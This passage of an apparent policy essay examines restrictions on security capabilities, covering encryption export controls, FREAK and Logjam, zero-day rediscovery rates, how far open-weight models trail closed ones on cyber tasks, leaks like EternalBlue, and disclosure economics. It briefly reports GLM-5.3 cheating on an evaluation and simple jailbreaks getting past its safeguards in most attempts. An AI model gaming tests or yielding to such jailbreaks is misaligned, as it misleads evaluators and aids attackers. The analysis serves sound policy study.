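That distinction between paper and diskette also raised a free speech question. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department an encryption program and papers explaining it, and he later sued over the licensing rules. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules in effect required scientists to get a license before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

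The court withdrew this ruling later that year, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records, though people often cite it as settling that code is speech. The government then relaxed its rules, and a lower court eventually dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Other courts had reached different conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the outcome generally depended on whether judges saw the software as expression or as a working device. Even a constitutional right to publish would not show that publication makes people safer, since the law could protect exploit code whose release does net harm.

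The government relaxed its controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports if the manufacturer promised to develop a *key recovery* feature, which would let the authorities obtain the key. In 1998 it dropped that condition. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) describes the main change, which came in January 2000. After a one-time technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Foreign governments could buy widely available retail products. Programmers could post open source code on the internet if they sent the department a copy or the address.

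Some controls therefore survived, including licenses for sales of more specialized products to foreign governments. Commerce Secretary William Daley called the change an adjustment to "marketplace realities" and did not say that the controls had failed. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce still argued that they could be "very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. The relaxation is so far from a clear admission of failure that it is only weak evidence that the defensive argument was right. Exporters with money at stake pressed hard for the change, and the government might have yielded even if the controls had been good for security.

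### A cost that appeared fifteen years later

Some of the harm to defenders became visible only in 2015. During the 1990s, designers of the protocols that protect web traffic included weakened "export-grade" options so that American software could communicate legally abroad while remaining secure at home. These options limited *public keys*, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, to 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer than secret keys because an attacker can work backwards from them mathematically without trying every possibility. When the rules changed, many operators left the weakened options on in case an old program needed them.

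In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that could let an attacker on the network between a browser and a website downgrade their connection to an export-grade key. On the day of the announcement, daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that such keys were still accepted by 36.7 percent of web servers with certificates that browsers trust, and by 26.3 percent of all servers offering encrypted web connections. Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar weakness in another method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains and 14.8 percent of mail servers that offered encryption for incoming mail.

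These figures don't measure how many users had messages stolen, because an attacker also needed control of a point on the network and, for FREAK, a victim whose browser had a particular bug. But the possible victims included people who had never used an export-grade product and believed they had a strong connection. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that the designers of the export rules intended the shorter keys to be breakable only by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. By 2016 anyone could break one for about $100, according to Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016).

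Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before engineers designed the protocol. That seems right, though others were also at fault. Programmers introduced the browser bugs, and operators had fifteen years to switch off an option that nobody needed. Most operators acted quickly after FREAK was announced. A week later, only 6.5 percent of the trusted servers still accepted the weak keys, and a year later 1.8 percent did. Repair was much slower after DROWN, a third flaw of this family, announced in March 2016. It initially affected 33 percent of all encrypted web servers, and 28 percent remained vulnerable after 25 days. To fix it, an operator might have to track down old software on a different machine.

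The decision rule counts only what defenders lose while a restriction lasts, so it leaves out harm that comes after repeal. That harm arose here because the government made companies distribute a weaker tool. If the restriction had only withheld strong encryption, foreigners would have been unprotected for a time, but attackers would have had no weak option to revive after the repeal.

### Defensive value today and the demand for access

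The US government, which once restricted encryption, now recommends it. In 2024 it disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies and obtained call records, the communications of some people in politics and government, and information about court-ordered surveillance requests. That December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The sender and recipient hold the keys to these messages, so someone who has broken into the telephone company gets only scrambled text. People could follow this advice within minutes by installing a free application, whereas the companies needed months to remove the intruders.

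The dispute over police access continued after this advice. The Federal Bureau of Investigation also recommended encryption after the intrusions, but it prefers what it calls "responsibly managed" encryption, which a provider can unlock under a court order. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup protection from British users. That June, the European Commission published a plan to improve police access to data, which included further work on encryption.

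These proposals differ from the old export controls. Adrian points out that anyone with enough computing power can break a weakened key, while a backdoor is supposed to open only for its owner. FREAK is therefore not direct proof that every access scheme will fail, but it does show how a weakness intended for one government can become available to others. Salt Typhoon's access to surveillance information raises the same worry about systems built for lawful interception. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) describes products for sale or free download all over the world. A criminal who distrusts one country's messaging services can use another's, but many criminals are careless, and access laws would still catch some of them.

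### The case under the decision rule

Encryption scores very high on the defenders' side of the rule. Conversion is close to 1. Need is also close to 1, because almost nothing safer can keep a message secret on a network that others control. The harm encryption can prevent is large, because nearly everyone who uses a bank, a telephone or a computer network is a defender.

If need and conversion are both 0.9 and the other invented numbers from the earlier example stay the same, defenders lose 58 units of protection under a broad restriction. To break even, the restriction then has to keep the capability from attackers for about seven months of every year, instead of 39 days.

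How long the export controls delayed access to strong encryption depended on the attacker. Major powers had their own cryptography, and a well-organized criminal group could download or pirate a good product, so the controls barely delayed them. For surveillance targets who used whatever came with their software, the delay may have lasted years. The availability of encryption abroad therefore supports the case against controls less than its advocates supposed, and the enormous defensive value of encryption supports it more. If these targets included people planning serious violence, the benefit of reading their messages could also have been large.

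Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check that, because what they learned from weakly encrypted messages is secret. The best available substitute is the judgment of the National Research Council's committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances. It concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, but recommended that the government progressively relax the controls without eliminating them. So in 1996 a well-informed group accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one. Events since then mostly favor the strong claim. EFF broke encryption that used the key length the committee had thought adequate, the export-grade options endangered users long after the rules had changed, and far more of ordinary life came to depend on encrypted connections.

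The argument for encryption does not easily extend to tools that mainly break defenses, because those tools make nobody safer until someone uses them to develop a patch or other protection. Need and conversion might both be high for some of these tools, but an advocate has to show that in each case and cannot assume the values are the same as for encryption.

The closest parallel within cryptography is the machine that broke DES. EFF published its complete design, which could have helped eavesdroppers as well as researchers. Publication was probably beneficial because it discredited a false official claim and stronger algorithms were already available to anyone who wanted to switch. Publishing a method of attack is much riskier when no replacement is ready or when users will take years to install it. The DES case is a better precedent than the victory of Zimmermann's side over restrictions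 on encryption itself for later disputes, such as those over export controls on intrusion software or the code-breaking methods that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026.

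## How long a restriction delays attackers

The encryption controls delayed some surveillance targets for years and others only for the afternoon it took to type in the code, and nobody could measure either delay well. Researchers have better figures for software flaws and AI models. A secret flaw stays exclusive until someone else finds it, so they have measured how often outsiders find the same flaws. A withheld model stays exclusive until someone releases an equally capable one, so they have also measured how far freely available models trail the best ones. Secret flaws and withheld models can also leak, but the rate of leaks is harder to estimate.

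### Rediscovery of secret flaws

A government agency that discovers a zero-day can report it to the vendor or keep it for spying. If the agency keeps it, everyone who uses the software stays exposed, and the danger depends largely on whether someone else independently finds the same vulnerability, which is called *rediscovery*.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a stock of this kind for the RAND Corporation in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. A private group of exploit developers gave them records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and they checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. For an owner who regularly discards exploits once their flaws become public, they calculated that the median share outsiders found and disclosed was 5.76 percent in a year and 0.87 percent in a 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, the flaws behind about 40 percent of the exploits had become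 public.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris got higher figures from a different kind of record. They examined 2,679 reported vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source projects and found that 12.7 percent had been reported independently by two parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android operating system, but only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, an encryption library with patchy records. OpenSSL's list credits only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, although two teams found it within days of each other.

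Much of the difference comes from who was looking for flaws and what kind they wanted. BUSBY's specialists wanted flaws they could exploit reliably, mostly in closed-source products such as Microsoft's. Many researchers look for flaws in Chrome and Android, many of them hoping for a reward, and some of the flaws they report are easy to find.

The time windows differ too. Herr and colleagues could detect a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, because people gain little by reporting a flaw that already has a patch. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of flaws had a second finder within a month and 10.2 percent within a year. In Android, the figures were 13.9 and 21.9 percent. Most of the rediscoveries they saw within a year therefore came in the first month, so multiplying the monthly figure by twelve, or compounding the yearly figure over a decade, would give meaningless results.

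Ablon and Bogart's 5.76 percent is a median, so it doesn't reflect how high the rate was in the worst years. The quarterly median of 0.87 percent would compound to only 3.4 percent a year, and the median for 30-day periods was zero. They also estimated that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a model in which the risk is constant over time. That implies a higher yearly rate of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 percent. The rate is higher partly because the survival estimate uses 127 of the exploits and omits, among others, flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and flaws in abandoned products.

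If the chance that someone else finds and discloses a flaw in any given year is r, the chance that this has happened after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Years kept secret | At 5.76 percent a year | At 13.5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 26% | 52% |
| 7 | 34% | 64% |

A rate that sounds negligible for one year is thus substantial if an agency keeps the flaw for five. The number of flaws the agency holds also matters. If it holds 50, the chance that outsiders disclose at least one within a year is about 95 percent at the lower rate, assuming the discoveries are independent.

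Neither study could observe the event that matters most, a hostile agency or criminal group finding the flaw and keeping it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticized the RAND figures for this, since they count public disclosures. In the first version of *Taking Stock*, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues tried to account for such cases by combining their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's holdings. They suggested that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this calculation in October because no public research shows what the government's flaws are like. They also lowered their Chrome and Firefox rates after discarding false duplicates.

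Both studies also predate AI tools that find flaws in bulk. Ablon and Bogart thought that BUSBY's low rate might reflect its unusual targets and techniques, since automatic testing often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading code. When thousands of people run similar models on the same code, their findings overlap more. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that the kernel's security list had begun receiving duplicate reports every day, as different people found the same bug with similar AI tools. This is one maintainer's observation, not a measured rate, and it covers only people who report what they find. But it suggests that the 2017 figures are a lower bound for software that many people now scan with AI.

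Even a correct rediscovery rate would usually overstate how long a restriction delays attackers, because the delay also ends when they get an equivalent capability. Attackers who want to get into a particular network rarely care which flaw they use. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit, so keeping one flaw secret may delay an attack by only weeks, even if it keeps that flaw from attackers for years.

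### How far open-weight models trail

When a company withholds a hacking model, attackers need a substitute that matches the model's general ability, not just knowledge of one flaw. Open-weight models are the natural substitutes to measure, since anyone can run them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI staff gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and 8 needed an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a success rate similar to the open-weight model's and counted the months between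 the two releases.

AISI also used a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to break into and cross without help. The range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

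The research group Epoch AI published its estimate in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimate uses an index that Epoch AI had built earlier in the year by putting results from about fifteen benchmarks on one scale. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model constructs exploits. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and matched it with Opus 4.6.

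| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering that the testers used different tasks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk, but there is no sign in Epoch AI's later figure that it is still shrinking. Open-weight models also seem to lag more in hacking than in general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months across all kinds of tasks, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight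 model 93 days behind in early December.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", even though it matched a closed model that was only four months old. Closed models had made a jump in those four months, and AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump.

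In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could already build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag differs slightly. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches those of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two accounts can both be right, since a model may be able to build such exploits well before it can do so as reliably as the leading model. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and had withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, so it had reasons to present both the head start and the new threat as real.

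### From benchmarks to real attacks

The delay in real attacks could be longer than the lag in tests. AISI's ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there may fail against a guarded network. Criminals also need time to build a model into their operations. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the testing company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking the rules of one of Irregular's evaluations, though the model also succeeded at multi-stage attacks.

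Other factors shorten the delay. AISI did not tune the open-weight models to get the most out of them, as a determined attacker might. These models also cost less to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus may not need the better model. Keeping a model's parameters private also does not delay attackers who can use the closed model itself. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, for a spying campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI.

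Safeguards further complicate the comparison. The testers match an open-weight model with a closed one of equal ability, but an ordinary attacker who asks the closed model for help may be refused. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. If that holds outside Anthropic's own tests, the release of a capable open-weight model helps such an attacker more than one would expect from benchmark scores, and the restriction had been delaying him by more than the time between the closed and open releases.

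Unreleased models make the delay harder to measure. Closed developers have stronger models in their laboratories than on the market, so the gap between the best AI in existence and the best downloadable AI is larger than any of these figures. But a restriction delays attackers only from the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale to everyone. If a company finishes a model in January, gives it to defenders in March and would otherwise have sold it to everyone in March, an equal open-weight model in August means a delay of five months, not seven. A Chinese laboratory or an intelligence service may also have a strong model months before anyone outside can test it. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.3 before it released the parameters.

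The lag may also depend on the restriction, because rivals can catch up by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026); Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If they were right, a lag measured while the closed models were on sale understates how long rivals would need to match a model they could not query.

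Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew the opposite lesson from the same models, that no one can reserve such abilities for well-meaning users any longer. Like Williamson's claim that attackers will eventually have capable models, this leaves open how long they must wait. Closed models have also improved since then. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, tested without their cyber safeguards, broke through it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If downloadable models still lag by four to seven months, one will be able to do the same by about the summer of 2027.

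### Leaks

A leak can end the delay overnight for a whole stock of flaws, whereas rediscovery exposes them one at a time. The most damaging known case is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. After learning of a theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other NSA tools.

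On May 12, four weeks after the publication, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

Herr and colleagues noted that, before the theft, outsiders had found and used only one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample, but the result is consistent with the low rediscovery rates in the RAND study. An agency that considered only the risk of rediscovery would have concluded that its stock of vulnerabilities was fairly safe.

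The tools had also reached a skilled rival before the public. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it called Buckeye, which others have linked to China, was using variants of NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tools. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed, which would mean that using a secret tool against a capable opponent can be enough to reveal it.

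Defenders can still disrupt criminal use of a restricted tool after it leaks, as they did with Cobalt Strike. Security teams use the program to imitate an intruder and test their defenses. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, but for years criminals have used pirated copies, often to prepare ransomware attacks. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a security group for the health industry obtained an American court order to disrupt the servers that controlled these copies. In June 2024 police in several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, gave internet providers a list of 690 IP addresses connected with criminal use. According to Europol, the providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week.

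Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80 percent in two years. It also said the average time between detecting a malicious server and shutting it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's own product and reputation were at stake, and its count covers only copies that investigators could see, so the count would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their servers better.

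Some criminals had already begun switching to similar tools, including Sliver, which is free and open source. The campaign shows that a restriction can be partly restored after a leak, at least when the stolen tool has to communicate with servers that someone can find. It does not show that attacks fell by 80 percent, or at all. As with the foreign encryption products, the delay depends on whether people who lost one tool could easily use another.

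### Different attackers, different delays

A well-funded intelligence service can search for software flaws itself, buy them or capture those that others have found. Herr and colleagues point out that it can also combine several minor vulnerabilities into one working exploit, while a less capable group may have to wait for a single flaw that is enough to break in. Withholding one exploit from such a service delays it little. Restricting a model that finds thousands of flaws may delay it longer, but a state with a strong AI industry can train its own model.

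Ordinary criminals lack these options, so a restriction could delay them much longer, but that delay may matter less than its length suggests. Sanabria (2026) observed in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers do well enough with flaws that are years old and that zero-day use had not yet risen. Criminals who rely on unpatched machines lose nothing when a government keeps a new flaw secret. Under the decision rule, the restriction therefore postpones a small marginal risk for a long time.

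This would change if a model did the whole job. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it makes attacks easier, and open-weight models are getting close. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can already turn a published Firefox fix into an exploit for about $1,000. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October, called "Black October", as a sign that the cyber risks of AI were beginning to materialize. But the disclosures may equally have come from defenders working harder, and they do not show which models anyone used.

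A restriction is probably most useful for delaying mid-level attackers, such as organized ransomware groups and the hacking units of smaller states, which have the skill and motive to use a strong model but could not build one. North Korea fit this pattern when it used the EternalBlue exploit within a month of getting it for free. For these attackers, the open-weight lag, about four to seven months in 2026, is a reasonable first estimate of the delay.

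### What a few months are worth

The decision rule counts harm that a restriction delays as harm prevented. This is correct only if defenders act during the delay.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers with a new model do 10 units of harm a month until defenders repair the flaws it can exploit, and that the repairs take a year. If both sides get the model on the same day, the total harm is 120 units. If a restriction holds attackers back for five months and defenders start work immediately, attackers have only seven months left and do 70 units of harm. If defenders wait until the attacks begin, the total is still 120 units, but the harm starts five months later.

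Postponing harm has some value, but most of the benefit in this example comes from the repairs. Defenders need either the restricted model or another way to find the same flaws if they are to make those repairs in time. If a restriction keeps the model from everyone, the delay could therefore pass with few repairs made. Anthropic tried to avoid this by releasing Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. In the example, though, finding a flaw reduces the harm only once the flaw is repaired.

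Defenders do not always use the time they have. When WannaCry struck, Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which the patch covered.

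## What publishing vulnerabilities and attack tools does to attacks and fixes

Microsoft's March 2017 patch for the EternalBlue flaw protected users who installed it, but it also revealed to attackers where the flaw was. Anything published about a vulnerability informs both defenders and attackers, so people who find one have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. They mostly follow one of three practices.

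Under *secrecy*, the person who finds a flaw tells nobody, or tells only the vendor and sets no date for publication. Attackers learn nothing from the finder, and the vendor may fix the flaw quietly. This works if attackers don't find the flaw themselves and the vendor acts without outside pressure. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes the details immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and the vendor comes under pressure to fix the flaw.

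In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately, usually with a deadline after which the finder publishes anyway. CERT/CC, a US clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day limit. This approach is supposed to pressure vendors as full disclosure does, while keeping the details from attackers until there is a patch.

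### Whether finding flaws helps at all

All of this assumes that finding flaws is worthwhile in the first place. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* A finder who publishes is almost certain to cause some attacks, because many users patch late. A finder who keeps quiet causes none unless an attacker discovers the same flaw. Let p be the chance of that, C_pub the harm from attacks after publication, and C_priv the extra harm from attacks while only the attackers know. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

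p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a tenth as much harm as public ones, p has to exceed 91 percent.

The size of p depends on how many flaws there are. If there are very many, two people will seldom find the same one, and removing a few hundred hardly helps. If flaws are running out, reports about a given version of a program should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and found no clear trend for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only one of four years showed a significant decline. Pooling all 1,391 usable records, which exaggerates any decline, still gave a half-life of about two and a half years.

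Rescorla added that keeping flaws secret has some value even if attackers eventually find them all, because it delays the harm. If people value avoiding harm a year from now 3 percent less than avoiding it today, publication is worthwhile only if secret attacks would add at least 12 percent to the total harm. If they value it 12 percent less, that threshold rises to 52 percent.

On a cryptography mailing list, one critic objected that different people often find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied this enough. The low rediscovery rates that researchers measured in 2017 mostly support Rescorla. Another critic replied that the security community learns from its mistakes and can eventually find solutions to whole classes of flaws. Rescorla had already excluded such research from his argument, which covers only routine discoveries of familiar types of flaw. He also noted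 that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, though attackers may discover the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's claim with better records. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and read old source code to date each flaw. Of 140 flaws reported in seven and a half years, 87 were present in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that finders had uncovered 68 percent of the old flaws, and that reports had slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42. The decline was slow, since half of the reported old flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. It also started later than Ozment had predicted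 in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005).

Ozment and Schechter attributed the disagreement partly to ICAT, which often omits older affected versions and so makes old flaws look new. But Rescorla had noticed this fault and argued that it would exaggerate a decline, so it does not easily explain why he failed to find one. The choice of software may explain more of the disagreement. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even OpenBSD had not improved, less careful projects presumably would not have either. But OpenBSD's improvement does not imply that less careful projects improved too, and it is weak evidence about Windows.

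Later studies also disagree. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD records to 22 years and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, although new code was not necessarily safer than old. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 379 reports from Mozilla and two Apache projects and found no sign that fixes were becoming rarer. In Mozilla, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. That points to a problem with all these studies, which count reports but don't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) concluded from a decade of data that factors outside the software affect discovery rates much more than its quality does.

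The OpenBSD result makes Rescorla's condition easier to meet, though it does not refute his argument. If people find 68 percent of a program's flaws within about seven years, p can be as high as 0.68 over that period. Ignoring discounting, publishing is then worthwhile if secret attacks would do at least 48 percent as much harm as public ones. Whether they would do that much depends on how attackers behave.

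### How vendors respond to publicity and deadlines

Supporters of full disclosure claim that it makes vendors patch sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public vulnerability database. A vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day if the flaw was public. If that daily chance stayed constant, a patch that takes 100 days when the flaw is undisclosed would take a little over 40 if it were public.

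The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the study's records from 2001 to 2003 and found the opposite in a simple comparison, where public flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. Both results can be right if people report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fix serious flaws first. Privately reported flaws would then be patched sooner overall, even though publicity speeds up the repair of any given flaw. Arora and colleagues tried to allow for such differences, but finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than their estimate.

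Full disclosure may not minimize harm, even if it produces the fastest patch. Arora, Telang and Xu explained why in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), using a mathematical model in which a public body sets the deadline after which a vendor's flaw is made public. As Schneier had argued, an unpatched flaw hurts users more than the vendor, so a vendor left alone takes longer to patch than is best for society as a whole. A deadline gives the vendor a stronger reason to patch sooner, because attacks will increase once the flaw is public.

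An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Writing a patch in t days costs the vendor 1,000/t units. Attacks cause 1 unit of loss a day while the flaw is secret and 16 a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses and chooses the patch date that minimizes its total cost.

| Policy | Vendor patches on day | Losses from attacks | Cost of patch | Total |
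|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 100 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 90-day deadline | 90 | 90 | 11 | 101 |
| 30-day deadline | 30 | 30 | 33 | 63 |
| 10-day deadline | 25 | 250 | 40 | 290 |
| Full disclosure | 25 | 400 | 40 | 440 |

A deadline works here only if the vendor would rather meet it than miss it. Any deadline shorter than 25 days exposes users without producing an earlier patch. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is the best policy. The right deadline depends on the vendor and the flaw, so a single 90-day limit will be too long for some repairs and too short for others.

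Vendors seem to adapt to deadlines. By Project Zero's own figures, they took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws that the team reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. The figures have no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed, such as larger security teams at the big vendors.

### How attackers respond

The example assumed that attacks become 16 times as harmful when an unpatched flaw becomes public. Real estimates of this effect vary enormously.

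In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 *honeypots*, computers that have no legitimate users and exist only to record attacks. They observed traffic for nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003 and matched it to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, only 44 of which attracted any attacks. By comparing how attacks on published and secret vulnerabilities changed between periods, they estimated that publication adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

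That estimate seems to contain a sign error. Between two of the periods, average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publication drops to about 0.25. The remaining effect depends on a single earlier period, when attacks on secret flaws happened to fall sharply. The same correction removes almost all of the apparent benefit of patching a known flaw, which was 0.48 fewer attacks a day. A separate regression, which compares each flaw with itself over time, put the effect of publication at only 0.11. The honeypots therefore provide weak evidence that publication increases attacks and hardly any evidence of how much.

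Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after the patch and the details were published together. They inferred that attackers learn from the patch itself. These averages come from few flaws, but the explanation is plausible because a patch identifies the faulty lines of code.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used far more data. According to their article for LSE, they analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that finders had fully disclosed with flaws disclosed through a limited process. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms. The effect was stronger when people were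 reporting many vulnerabilities.

Full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks, according to a summary by Temple University. It made them happen earlier, when fewer users had patched the flaw. Early attacks are more likely to succeed, so the same number of attempts can do more damage. Mitra and Ransbotham could not measure the damage directly because intrusion alerts record attempts, not successes. Their alerts also came from firms that paid for monitoring, and these firms probably patched faster than most.

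Neither study captures much of what happens before anyone publishes. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras studied this period using records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They searched for malicious files that had reached these computers before the flaws those files exploited became public. They found 18 zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously recognized as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Rescorla had relied on an estimate that attackers could keep a flaw to themselves for about a month, so he probably underestimated C_priv.

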